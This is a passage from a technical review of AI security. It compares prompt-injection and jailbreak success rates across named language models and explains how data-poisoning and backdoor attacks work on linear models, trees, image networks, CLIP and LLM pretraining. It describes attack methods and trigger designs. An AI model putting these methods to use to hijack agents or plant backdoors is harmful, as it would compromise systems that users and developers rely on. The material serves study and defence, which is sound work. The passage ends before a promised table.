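Figures are comparable within a column but not between columns, because the tasks, attacks and numbers of attempts differ. Opus 5 was harder to hijack than Sol in both tests, by a factor of ten in one and about three in the other. This agreement is useful because each tester had an interest in the result. Anthropic was comparing its own models with competitors', and PromptArmor sells security services and advertises its benchmark's high success rates.

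Anthropic ran the IPI benchmark on its own models without extra safeguards and on its competitors' models through their public services, which may have included safeguards. Any such safeguards would have helped the competitors, so they can't explain Anthropic's lead. PromptArmor ran every model at medium effort, but the notes to its ranking don't mention safeguards. The margins of error overlap for some neighbouring models in that ranking, including Astra and Opus 5.

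In OpenAI's own tests, the GPT-5.6 models ranked in the opposite order from the IPI results. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, indirect attacks succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. These rates are averages per attempt across OpenAI's test environments, so they shouldn't be compared directly with the 15-attempt figures. Still, a buyer who read only one set of results would choose Luna from OpenAI's or Sol from the IPI's.

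Results also differ for direct attacks, where OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded in only about 0.05% of attempts against Sol. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra claims that Astra is significantly more robust than Sol to jailbreaks, which are also direct attacks, so the FrontierBreach figures are better evidence that Astra improved against hidden instructions.

The networking company Cisco tested 15 closed models from five developers. Its tactics, such as role-play and rewording a refused request, are mostly ones a user would try to get past a refusal. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports totals of 30,090 single prompts and 1,456 longer conversations. Cisco tested the models alone and recommends adding guardrails around them.

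| Model | Single prompt | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Nova Micro's result is odd because an attacker who can continue a conversation can always stop after one message, so they should do at least as well as an attacker limited to one. The single-turn and multi-turn tests probably also differed in their requests or scoring. Settings affected the results too. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode cut its multi-turn rate to 43.5%. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) notes that no public benchmark or model card Cisco reviewed showed this kind of variation.

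### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model resists 98% of attempts, an attacker who can make 50 independent attempts has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts usually aren't independent. The next table compares the formula's results for published single-attempt rates with what testers measured. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

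| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula overestimates every time, most likely because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks succeed 20% of the time on one of ten tasks and never on the other nine. The average success rate is 2%. After 50 attempts on each task, the attacker has almost certainly broken the one vulnerable task, which is 10% of the tasks, while the formula gives 64%.

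In Anthropic's computer-use test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 14 scenarios and succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.54% of attempts, or about 15 out of 2,800. All the successes were in a single scenario, so the average understates the danger to anyone whose use resembles that scenario.

Other kinds of dependence help the attacker. If he learns from each failure, later attempts are more likely to work, and the formula can underestimate his chances. Repeated attempts also give the defender more opportunities to notice him.

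An attacker can also put one instruction on a public web page that many agents will read. If the instruction has a 0.2% chance of hijacking each agent and 100,000 agents read the page, the attacker hijacks 200 on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

### Tools, safeguards and permissions

A model's susceptibility also depends on what it is doing. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, attacks in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

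Anthropic's later tests also measure the models with and without safeguards. In the coding and computer-use tests, the safeguards are *probes*, which check incoming material for injected instructions. In the browser test, they also include a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The table gives the number of scenarios in which at least one attack worked, first without safeguards and then with them. All the models used extended thinking.

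| Model | Coding (40 scenarios, 200 attempts each) | Computer use (14 scenarios, 200 attempts each) | Browser (129 scenarios, 10 attempts each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 13; 4 | 1; 1 | 11; 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 23; 15 | 7; 8 | 81; 1 |
| Sonnet 5 | 7; 5 | 4; 4 | 9; 0 |
| Mythos 5 | 8; 11 | 4; 3 | 71; 0 |

Mythos 5 did about as well as Sonnet 5 in the coding test but far worse in the browser test without safeguards. The coding results may make the newest models look more resistant than they are, because Anthropic used an attacker optimised on earlier models and relied on its attacks transferring to newer ones. Safeguards seem to make results worse in two cases, but the differences are small enough to be chance.

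The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, is based on the zero in the browser column, a result that requires both safeguards. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real use, zero successful attacks would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%. Anthropic says that an attack has to defeat the two safeguards independently, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that detectors built on language models can fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor.

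They suggest designing systems on the assumption that injection will sometimes work. For example, a model with few permissions can read untrusted material, while a second model that never sees that material directly takes the actions. Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that the security organisation OWASP still ranks prompt injection as the greatest risk to applications built on language models.

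Restricting a model's permissions limits the harm when it follows an injected instruction, but doesn't change how often it follows one. If a mail assistant can only move messages between folders, a successful injection may hide an invoice. If it can also search old mail and send new messages, a successful injection could send the owner's correspondence to a stranger.

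## Poisoning of linear, tree and nearest-neighbour models

An attacker who poisons a model can change it only through the examples they get into its training data, so the model's susceptibility depends on how much each one can change it.

### How far one example can move a model

Suppose a lender predicts interest rates with the formula y = wx, where x is a feature of the loan and both x and y should lie between 0 and 1. It has 100 training records, each with x = 0.5 and y = 0.25, so w = 0.5 fits them exactly. An attacker who wants lower rates adds records with y = 0. The table shows the weight the lender gets by minimising the squared errors, the squared errors plus a penalty of 25w², or the absolute errors.

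| Added records | Squared errors | Squared errors with penalty | Absolute errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| One with x = 1 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Twenty with x = 1 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| One with x = 100 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The penalty, a form of regularisation, reduces the fall caused by twenty poisoned records from 44% to 29%, but the penalised weight was only half the correct value before the poisoning. With absolute errors, a record's influence doesn't grow with its error, so the poisoned records leave the weight unchanged until their x values add up to more than 50. Real data is noisier, and the weight would drift a little before then. None of the three methods withstands a single record with x = 100, so the lender has to reject values outside the permitted range.

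The same three factors appear in a standard approximation from statistics. If training minimises the average loss over n examples plus a penalty, adding one example z shifts the parameters θ by about

−(1/n) × H⁻¹ × ∇ℓ(z, θ)

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the new example's loss with respect to the parameters, and H measures how sharply the training objective curves around its minimum. The loss function and the feature values determine the gradient, while regularisation increases the curvature.

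For example, an SVM uses the hinge loss, which is zero for examples classified correctly by at least the margin and grows linearly otherwise. The length of its gradient with respect to the weights is at most ‖x‖, the length of the example. With a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖², one of n training examples can therefore move the weights by at most about ‖x‖/(nλ). A linear kernel doesn't limit ‖x‖, but a Gaussian kernel does, because it in effect maps every input to a vector of length 1.

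### How an attacker finds harmful examples

The attacker faces the two-level problem that Cavallaro and De Cristofaro describe: he chooses the poisoned examples D*, and ordinary training on the clean data plus D* then produces the parameters θ*. If he wants errors on inputs in general, he solves

max over D* of W(D′, θ*)

where W is the trained model's loss on clean data D′.

*Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) solved this problem approximately for linear regression. The attack copies some genuine records and moves the copies' responses towards the opposite end of the range. It then adjusts the copies one at a time by following the gradient of W, as in the attacks that Demontis and colleagues studied, and retrains the model after each change.

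The gradient of the training loss is zero at the trained parameters θ* and must stay zero when a record changes. The attack uses this condition to derive linear equations for the resulting change in θ*. The method is exact for convex losses, which have no misleading local minima, but the attacker has to approximate for neural networks.

Jagielski and colleagues also showed that each step of the search pushes a record further from the regression line and further in the direction the line has already moved, so the most harmful records end up near the corners of the permitted range. They used this finding to design a much simpler attack, which draws random records with the same averages and correlations as the training data, rounds every feature to 0 or 1, and sets the response to 0 or 1, whichever does more harm. The attacker needs to query the model but doesn't need to know the learning algorithm.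 On house-price data, the attack took about a tenth of a second, compared with more than five minutes for the full search. It was usually somewhat weaker, but it did 11% more damage in one of six comparisons.

### Attacks on a spam filter, an SVM and regression

Three early demonstrations used very different budgets.

| Target | Poisoning budget | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| SpamBayes | 101 emails added to 10,000 (1%) | 36% of legitimate mail misclassified |
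| Linear SVM for digits | 1 image added to 100 (1%) | Error up from 2–5% to 15–20% |
| LASSO regression for drug doses | Roughly 100 records (20%) | Half of predicted doses changed by 139% or more |

SpamBayes gives every word a score that depends on how often it appears in spam. Before smoothing, the score is s/(s + h), where s is the share of spam emails that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate emails that do. In an inbox with 5,000 of each, if "budget" appears in 50 legitimate emails and no spam, its score is 0. After the filter trains on 101 more spam emails that each contain a whole dictionary, s is about 2% and h is still 1%, so the score rises to 0.66. A word found in 1,000 legitimate emails and 200 spam emails would rise only from 0.17 to 0.23. The attack mainly works through less common words, and most emails contain some of those.

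The smoothing pulls scores towards a neutral value, much as regularisation would, but its effect weakens as a word appears in more emails. Nothing limits how many words an email may contain, so one email can change nearly a hundred thousand scores. The 36% figure comes from *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, who replaced the dictionary with the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of newsgroup posts. That list worked better because it included slang and common misspellings.

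In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked linear SVMs that distinguished between two handwritten digits. They copied a genuine image, gave it the wrong label, and altered its pixels step by step to raise the error on 500 other images. A seven labelled "one" gradually straightened until it looked more like a one. The wrong label alone did much less damage than the finished image, so an owner who tests a model only with randomly flipped labels will underestimate the damage an attacker could do. With a linear kernel, the possible damage had no upper limit, so Biggio and colleagues had to restrict how far the image could move from the training data.

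The figures for the single image come from example runs, and results varied widely because the training sets were so small. The attacker also knew the training data and chose the label, but a spammer can't count on choosing labels when other people sort the mail.

For regression, Jagielski and colleagues sampled 1,400 records from each of three datasets and trained on a third of them. One task was to predict patients' doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, from genetic and other information. With 20% poisoning, the doses predicted by LASSO, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights, changed by at least 139% for half the patients and at least 359% for a tenth of them. (The paper's text calls these figures averages, but its table lists them as quantiles.) The changes were even larger for ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, at 151% and 460%.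 Ordinary regularisation didn't make either model safe. Most outsiders could control far less than 20% of the data, but 8% was enough to change half the doses by about 75%.

Jagielski and colleagues also proposed a defence called TRIM, which limits the influence of poisoned records during training. It fits a model, keeps only the records with the smallest errors, refits the model to those, and repeats until the result settles. In most of their tests, the final error was within 1% of the error without poisoning. They had less success with the defence used for SpamBayes, which rejected emails that made the filter worse in trial training. It had caught every dictionary email sent to SpamBayes, but it didn't reliably help here because each poisoned record did too little harm on its own.

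TRIM also comes with a guarantee. If the attacker adds a fifth as many records as the owner has, the average squared error of unregularised regression on at least one subset containing 80% of the clean records is at most 1.25 times its normal level. But the guarantee applies only if TRIM finds the best possible selection of records, which it may not do, and the owner has to specify how many records are poisoned. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, tested a different defence on 26 datasets and concluded that it effectively mitigated both their own attack and earlier ones.

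### Why some datasets are hard to poison

An attack that fails doesn't prove that a better one would fail too. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore calculated an approximate limit on what any attack could do. Suppose the attacker adds ε times as many examples as the owner has, all from a permitted set. For any model θ,

worst-case loss ≤ average clean loss of θ + ε × (largest loss of θ on a permitted example)

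This holds because the owner trains by minimising total loss, so the trained model's total can't be higher than the total for θ. The poisoned part of θ's total is largest when every poisoned example is a copy of the worst one permitted. The program then searches for the θ that gives the lowest limit, and the worst examples found during the search make up an actual attack.

The limit covers loss on the training data, so it is informative about new inputs only if the model does about equally well on both. In the experiments, the owner removed examples too far from their class average and trained an SVM on the rest. Steinhardt and colleagues also assumed that this filter removed nothing important from the clean data.

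An attacker who added about 3,900 examples (23% of the total) to 13,007 images of ones and sevens couldn't raise the error above 4% with any attack tried, and the calculated upper limit on the error was 7%. The limit for a set of dog and fish photographs was slightly higher, at 10%. But adding 750 poisoned reviews to 25,000 film reviews raised the error of a classifier that sorted reviews into positive and negative from 12% to 23%. The reviews contained 89,527 different words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review was positive or negative, so the attacker had many ways to build a harmful review that passed the filter.

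The filter in these tests used the true class averages, which a real owner doesn't know. When it used averages computed from the poisoned data, the attacker could shift those averages and change what the filter let through. With the same number of poisoned examples, the error rose to 40% on the digits and 22% on the photographs. Both datasets remained safe when the attacker added no more than 5% poisoned examples.

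In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared datasets by running four leading attacks on linear SVMs with no filter in place. They added poisoned examples equal to 3% of the number of clean ones and kept the worst result for each dataset.

| Dataset | Error before | Increase in error (points) | Separation / spread | Separation / permitted range |
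|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census incomes) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogs and fish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron spam | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron, borderline emails removed | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Suya and colleagues calculated the last two columns from distances measured along the direction of the clean model's weights. Separation is the distance between the two class averages, spread is the standard deviation within the classes, and the permitted range is the greatest distance between any two examples the attacker may use. Datasets with well-separated, compact classes and a small permitted range were hard to poison.

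If θ is the clean model, the inequality above explains why. Well-separated, compact classes keep the model's loss on clean data low, and a small permitted range limits its loss on the worst poisoned example. Suya and colleagues proved a more exact result for a simplified case with one feature and bell-shaped class distributions. On real data, they found only a correlation across seven datasets, two of which are versions of the same emails.

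Error before the attack was a poor predictor of how much poisoning would increase it. The Enron classifier with borderline emails removed had the lowest initial error and suffered the largest increase. Training set size also matters when comparing papers. Biggio and colleagues did severe damage with one poisoned image among 100, but a linear SVM trained on the full set of ones and sevens lost only 2.4 points when 3% was poisoned.

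Filtering the Enron data narrowed the permitted range enough to raise the value in the last column from 0.01 to 0.11. The attack still raised the error from 3.2% to 28.8%, compared with a rise from 2.9% to 34.8% without the filter. The classes overlapped as much as before, which probably limited the filter's effect.

Jagielski and colleagues found that their poisoning attacks did less damage to regression models trained on loan data, which a straight line fits poorly, than to those trained on data that lay close to a line. They suggest that when genuine records lie close to the line, poisoned records can be much further from it than any genuine one. Predictions on the loan data were already fairly inaccurate before the attack.

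### Differences between groups in one dataset

A dataset that resists poisoning overall may still contain groups that an attacker can easily target. In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) looked for the smallest number of poisoned examples that would make a linear SVM misclassify at least half of a chosen group.

Their clearest case comes from the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Among female clerical workers, the attack needed poisoned records equal to 7% of the 15,682 clean ones (about 1,100) for those listed as "not in family", but only 2% (about 310) for those listed as "unmarried". The groups were of similar size and the clean model classified both perfectly, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have shown the difference. In the comparison by Suya and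 colleagues, 3% poisoning raised the overall error on Adult by only about three points.

Across 2,736 groups in the Adult dataset, a group was harder to attack when misclassifying it caused a larger increase in loss on the rest of the data. Neither the group's size nor the clean model's accuracy on it predicted the difficulty. Rose and colleagues estimated this increase by generating models that misclassified at least half the group, choosing the one with the lowest loss on the clean training data, and comparing its loss with the clean model's. Attacks were easier when the difference was small, because few genuine records counteracted the poisoning.

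In some groups, this was because the attack made low earners look like high earners, which was easier where more people with the same characteristics really did earn over $50,000. Groups with similar shares of high earners still varied a lot. In artificial datasets, groups differed most when the classes were well separated. In one such dataset, the attacks needed from just over 5% to just under 36%, while in a poorly separated one they needed no more than 3.5% for any group shown. These numbers could fall if someone finds a stronger attack.

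### Why nearest neighbours and trees behave differently

A poisoned example with an extreme feature value can greatly change a linear model, but the extreme value gives the attacker no particular advantage against a nearest-neighbour classifier, because an example far from every real input is never selected as a neighbour. To do widespread damage, the attacker has to place examples throughout the regions where real inputs fall.

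A targeted attack is much easier. If k = 5, three mislabelled copies of the target email are enough to outvote the other two neighbours, even if the filter stores a million emails. With k = 101, the attacker would need 51 copies.

Decision trees also limit the effect of extreme feature values, because a value just past a threshold counts the same as one far beyond it. However, a small change in the data can alter which feature a tree tests. Suppose the training algorithm selects a tree's first test by counting how many of 100 training records each test classifies correctly. Test A gets 81 right and test B gets 80. An attacker adds two records that B gets right and A gets wrong, so B leads by 82 to 81. The tree now starts with B, and every branch below it may change. When one test is far ahead of the rest, adding two records does not change the choice.

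Boosted trees add a further risk, because a mislabelled record looks like an error for the next tree to correct.

### Voting among models trained on samples

Averaging many models trained on the same poisoned data gives little protection, since the poison may cause the same errors in every model. Training each model on a small random sample instead can keep poisoned examples out of most models' training data. This is a form of *bagging*, and each sample is called a bag.

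If 50 of 10,000 training examples are poisoned, a bag of m examples drawn at random with replacement contains no poisoned examples with probability (1 − 0.005)ᵐ, which is about 61% for bags of 100 and 0.7% for bags of 1,000.

An ordinary random forest trains each tree on a bag of examples drawn with replacement, as large as the whole dataset. If 50 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, an average bag contains about 32 of them, and the chance that a bag contains none is about 2 in 10²². The poisoning attacks that Demontis and colleagues transferred from other models hardly affected random forests, but this can't be because some trees were trained on clean bags. An attack designed for trees might do more damage.

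Small bags also make it possible to certify predictions. Suppose 75% of models trained on bags of 100 vote "spam" and the rest vote "legitimate". At most 39% of the bags contain poison. Even if every model trained on those bags voted "spam", 36% of all the models would be trained on clean bags and vote "spam", while at most 25% would vote "legitimate". "Spam" would therefore still win if only the models trained on clean bags voted, so the owner would have got the same answer without the 50 poisoned examples. In general, the winner's lead has to exceed the share of contaminated bags for the prediction to be certified.

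| Bag size | Clean bags | Vote needed to certify a choice between two classes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61% | 70% |
| 200 | 37% | 82% |
| 500 | 8% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 99.7% |
| 10,000 | Almost none | Practically impossible |

These figures assume an unlimited number of bags. An owner who trains only a few hundred models must require a larger lead to allow for chance.

The drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from very little data. Before any attack, the SVMs that Biggio and colleagues trained on 100 images had error rates of 2% to 5% on three pairs of digits, including ones and sevens. Suya and colleagues measured an error rate of 1.2% on ones and sevens with the full training set. Voting usually recovers some of the loss, but probably less on difficult tasks, where a model trained on 100 examples may be little better than guessing.

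The owner can choose the bag size based on how much of the data an outsider could realistically poison. If one example in 10,000 is poisoned, 90% of 1,000-example bags are clean, and a vote of 55% is enough.

### Certificates without random bags

An owner can avoid relying on chance by dividing the training data into separate parts and training one model on each. A fixed rule, such as a hash of the example's contents, assigns each example to a part, so an added example can change only one model's vote. Moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up reduces the lead by two, so r added examples cannot change the answer if the lead is greater than 2r.

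With 50 poisoned examples, the lead has to exceed 100 votes. Dividing 10,000 examples into 100 parts can't produce a lead that large, even if every model agrees. With 250 parts, a vote of 176 to 74 is enough, but each model trains on only 40 examples. The owner trades accuracy on ordinary inputs for protection against more poison, and can measure both on clean data before choosing the number of parts.

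The same rule applies to nearest-neighbour classifiers without any extra training. Each added example can displace at most one of the k neighbours, so the prediction withstands r poisoned examples if the winning class leads by more than 2r votes. A vote of 5 to 0 withstands two. To withstand 50, the classifier needs at least 101 neighbours that all agree, which are hard to find in a small dataset.

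For a single decision tree, a verifier has to consider every test that training could have selected if the attacker added up to r records. It follows the input down each resulting tree and checks that all the leaves it reaches give the same answer. At a leaf, the winning label must lead by more than r records, since each added record can give the other label one more vote. The number of possible trees grows quickly with depth and with r, so a practical verifier groups many of them together and may fail to certify some safe predictions. Shallow trees with large leaves are easier to certify but miss finer distinctions in the data.

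## Poisoning of neural networks and language models

A large neural network has enough weights to learn a rare pattern from a few examples without changing how it treats other inputs. This ability, called *capacity*, lets an attacker hide a backdoor in the network. A shallow decision tree has few leaves available for unusual records.

### Why clean test scores reveal little

Suppose a spam filter's owner trains a network on a million emails, and 100 of them, labeled "legitimate", contain an odd phrase that appears in no other email. The network can lower its training loss by treating the phrase as a sign of legitimate mail, without raising its loss on the other 999,900 emails. If the owner then tests the filter on 10,000 ordinary emails that don't contain the phrase, it scores about the same as a clean filter. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes was much easier to notice because its words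 also appeared in genuine mail.

A model with too little capacity may fail to learn a backdoor. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) trained image models of several sizes on poisoned data. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million learned it in some runs, and one with 30 million learned it every time. Choosing a small model is a weak defence, however, because the larger models were also more accurate.

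### Which layers the owner trains

An owner can train a network from random weights, fine-tune all the weights of a pretrained network, or freeze the pretrained layers and train only a new last layer. The frozen layers then turn each input into a list of numbers, its *features*, and the new layer is a linear classifier on those features.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, designed an attack for an adversary who knows the pretrained network but not the training data. He wants the model to mistake one particular image t, say of a fish, for a dog. He takes a picture b of a dog and computes

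p = argmin over x of ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f gives an image's features. The first term pulls the poisoned image's features towards those of the fish, and the second keeps its pixels close to the original dog. A person who checks the result sees a dog and labels it as one. To fit that label, the last layer has to move its boundary until the poisoned image is on the dog side, and the fish, which has nearly the same features, usually ends up there too.

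Shafahi and colleagues trained a network's last layer on 900 dog images, 900 fish images and one poisoned image. They repeated this for 1,099 targets, and the attack succeeded every time. The poisoned image rotated the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average, yet accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 points from 99.5%. The attack always succeeded partly because the layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 images to fit, so it could fit them all, including the poisoned one. Shafahi and colleagues say that an attacker can't generally expect 100% success.

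A single poisoned image failed when training could change all the layers of a smaller network. The image showed a frog, and the attack had exploited a flaw in the early layers to give it the features of an airplane. Retraining repaired the flaw, so the frog's features moved back among those of other frogs, while the target airplane's features stayed where they were.

To prevent this separation, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target, at 30% opacity, into each of 50 different poisoned images. The attack then made the network classify about 60% of target birds as dogs. When the aim was to have airplanes classified as frogs, it worked on 53% of randomly chosen airplanes and on 70% of the 50 airplanes about which the clean network was least confident. The network started from pretrained weights and trained for only ten passes through the data, so although they call this end-to-end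 training, the result applies to fine-tuning all the weights and is weak evidence about training from scratch.

### A common benchmark

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) tested six clean-label attacks under the same rules, both when training a new last layer and when training a network from scratch. The attacker could change each pixel of a poisoned image by at most 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the attacker controlled 1% of the training images, which meant 25 images for a new last layer and 500 for a network trained from scratch. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in more classes, the attacker controlled 250 images.

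The table gives attack success rates in percent. The bottom two rows are backdoor attacks, and the others each target a single image. Feature collision is the attack by Shafahi and colleagues. The two polytope attacks surround the target's features with those of several poisoned images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, features known | CIFAR-10, features unknown | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, features known | TinyImageNet, features unknown | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
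|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 49 | 2 | 4 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Bullseye polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 100 | 10.5 | 44 |
| Witches' Brew | – | – | 26 | – | – | 32 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

The Bullseye polytope attack almost always worked when the attacker knew the frozen network, and rarely otherwise. On CIFAR-10, its success rate fell from 85% with frozen features to 2.3% when the network was trained from scratch. This drop overstates the benefit of training from scratch, because the 2.3% averages three architectures and the attacker had prepared his images on only one of them. The same mix of known and unknown networks with frozen features would give 34%. On TinyImageNet, where the network trained from scratch had the attacker's architecture,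 the attack still worked 44% of the time. An owner who adds a last layer to a public checkpoint is the most vulnerable, since anyone can download the frozen part and compute its features.

Most of these figures are far below those in the papers that introduced the attacks. When Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated the original experiments, feature collision worked 92% of the time and convex polytope 88%. Randomly flipping and cropping the training images, which most developers do, cut these rates to 51% and 19%. The hidden-trigger backdoor's success rate fell from 69% to 18% when the victim used ResNet-18 instead of a variant of AlexNet, an older network. Feature collision worked only 7% of the time when the target image was mirrored, so an attacker can't rely on it to make a camera miss a particular car.

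With 1% of the images poisoned, success rates also changed as the dataset grew, but not in a consistent direction, and the ranking of two of the attacks reversed. A published success rate is therefore a poor estimate for a model with a different architecture, training procedure or amount of training data.

### Backdoors in image-text models

In the experiments with frozen features, the pretrained network was clean and the poison was in the later data. Carlini and Terzis instead poisoned the pretraining data, so anyone who used the resulting features also got the backdoor. They attacked CLIP, a model that learns from pictures and captions from the web. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and both produce lists of numbers called embeddings. *Contrastive* training makes the embeddings of an image and its caption similar and those of mismatched pairs dissimilar. To classify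 a picture, the user compares its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a basketball".

The attacker adds pictures that contain a small checkered patch and gives them captions about basketball. Training could fit these pairs by changing the text network, which would be useless to the attacker. The attacker therefore uses many different captions, so that it is easier to change how the model embeds the one patch than how it embeds all the captions.

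With 300 poisoned pairs among 3 million (0.01%), the patch made the model choose the attacker's class about half the time. Adding the patch to two unrelated images raised their similarity from about 0.1 to 0.78. Attacks on one particular image succeeded 40% of the time with only three poisoned pairs. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower accuracy on clean images. The backdoor did not always carry over to linear classifiers trained on CLIP's embeddings, which some users train instead of comparing the embeddings with phrases.

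Carlini and Terzis then varied the amount of clean data. Using 300 poisoned pairs had almost the same effect with 50,000 training pairs as with 3 million, although the poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned pairs, the backdoor remained effective in training sets of up to a million pairs but weakened at 2 and 3 million. A fixed number of poisoned pairs can therefore be enough for a wide range of dataset sizes, but not for all of them.

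Later work can use much larger poisoning budgets. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) tested backdoor removal on CLIP using 1,500 poisoned pairs among 500,000. That is five times the number and thirty times the share of poisoned pairs that gave Carlini and Terzis a 50% success rate.

### Boosted trees and a network on the same malware data

Models other than neural networks can also learn a rare trigger. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) attacked boosted trees and a four-layer neural network, both trained on the same 2,351 features of the same 600,000 Windows files. The network was slightly more accurate before the attack.

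In this clean-label attack, the attacker gets harmless files with a chosen combination of feature values into the training data and later gives their malware the same combination. Severi and colleagues chose the combination using SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributes to a model's decision. One version of the attack picks influential features and gives them values that point only weakly to either class, so little of the other training data contradicts the poisoned files. Another version uses a combination already common in harmless files, which makes the poisoned files harder to spot.

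With 6,000 poisoned files (1%) and an eight-feature trigger, the trees detected less than 3% of the triggered malware that a clean model would have caught. With 1,500 poisoned files, they still missed more than half of it. The network was generally harder to backdoor. With 1% of files poisoned, its detection rate was about 5% for a 32-feature trigger and under 1% for a 128-feature trigger. The size of the trigger affected the network more than the number of poisoned files did. Accuracy on clean files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points for the trees and stayed close to its original level for the network.

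These figures are for an attacker who can set any feature to any value found in harmless files. In practice, some features are hashes that an attacker can't easily control, and others depend on each other. Severi and colleagues built a tool that could set 17 features while keeping the file intact. When the attacker used only these features and prepared the trigger on a surrogate model, the trees detected 55% of the malware carrying it and the network 57%. The network had a real advantage against the less restricted attacker, but the difference against this more realistic one was too small to be a reason for choosing either model.

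### A near-constant number of documents

Language models learn from far more data than malware detectors, and much of it comes from the public web. Earlier studies of poisoning during pretraining usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of this data, such as 0.1%. If so, larger models are harder to poison because the attacker has to supply more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in the largest pretraining poisoning experiments up to that time.

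The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the smallest model had 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and repeated the training with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

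Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a short trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attacker wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the *perplexity* of the output, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

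All the models trained with 250 poisoned documents learned the backdoor, with increases above 200 by the end of training. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. Models of different sizes learned the backdoor at about the same point in training, when they had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text.

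The next table shows how many documents, at 1,680 tokens each, the attacker would have needed if they had instead had to poison the same share of the training data for every model.

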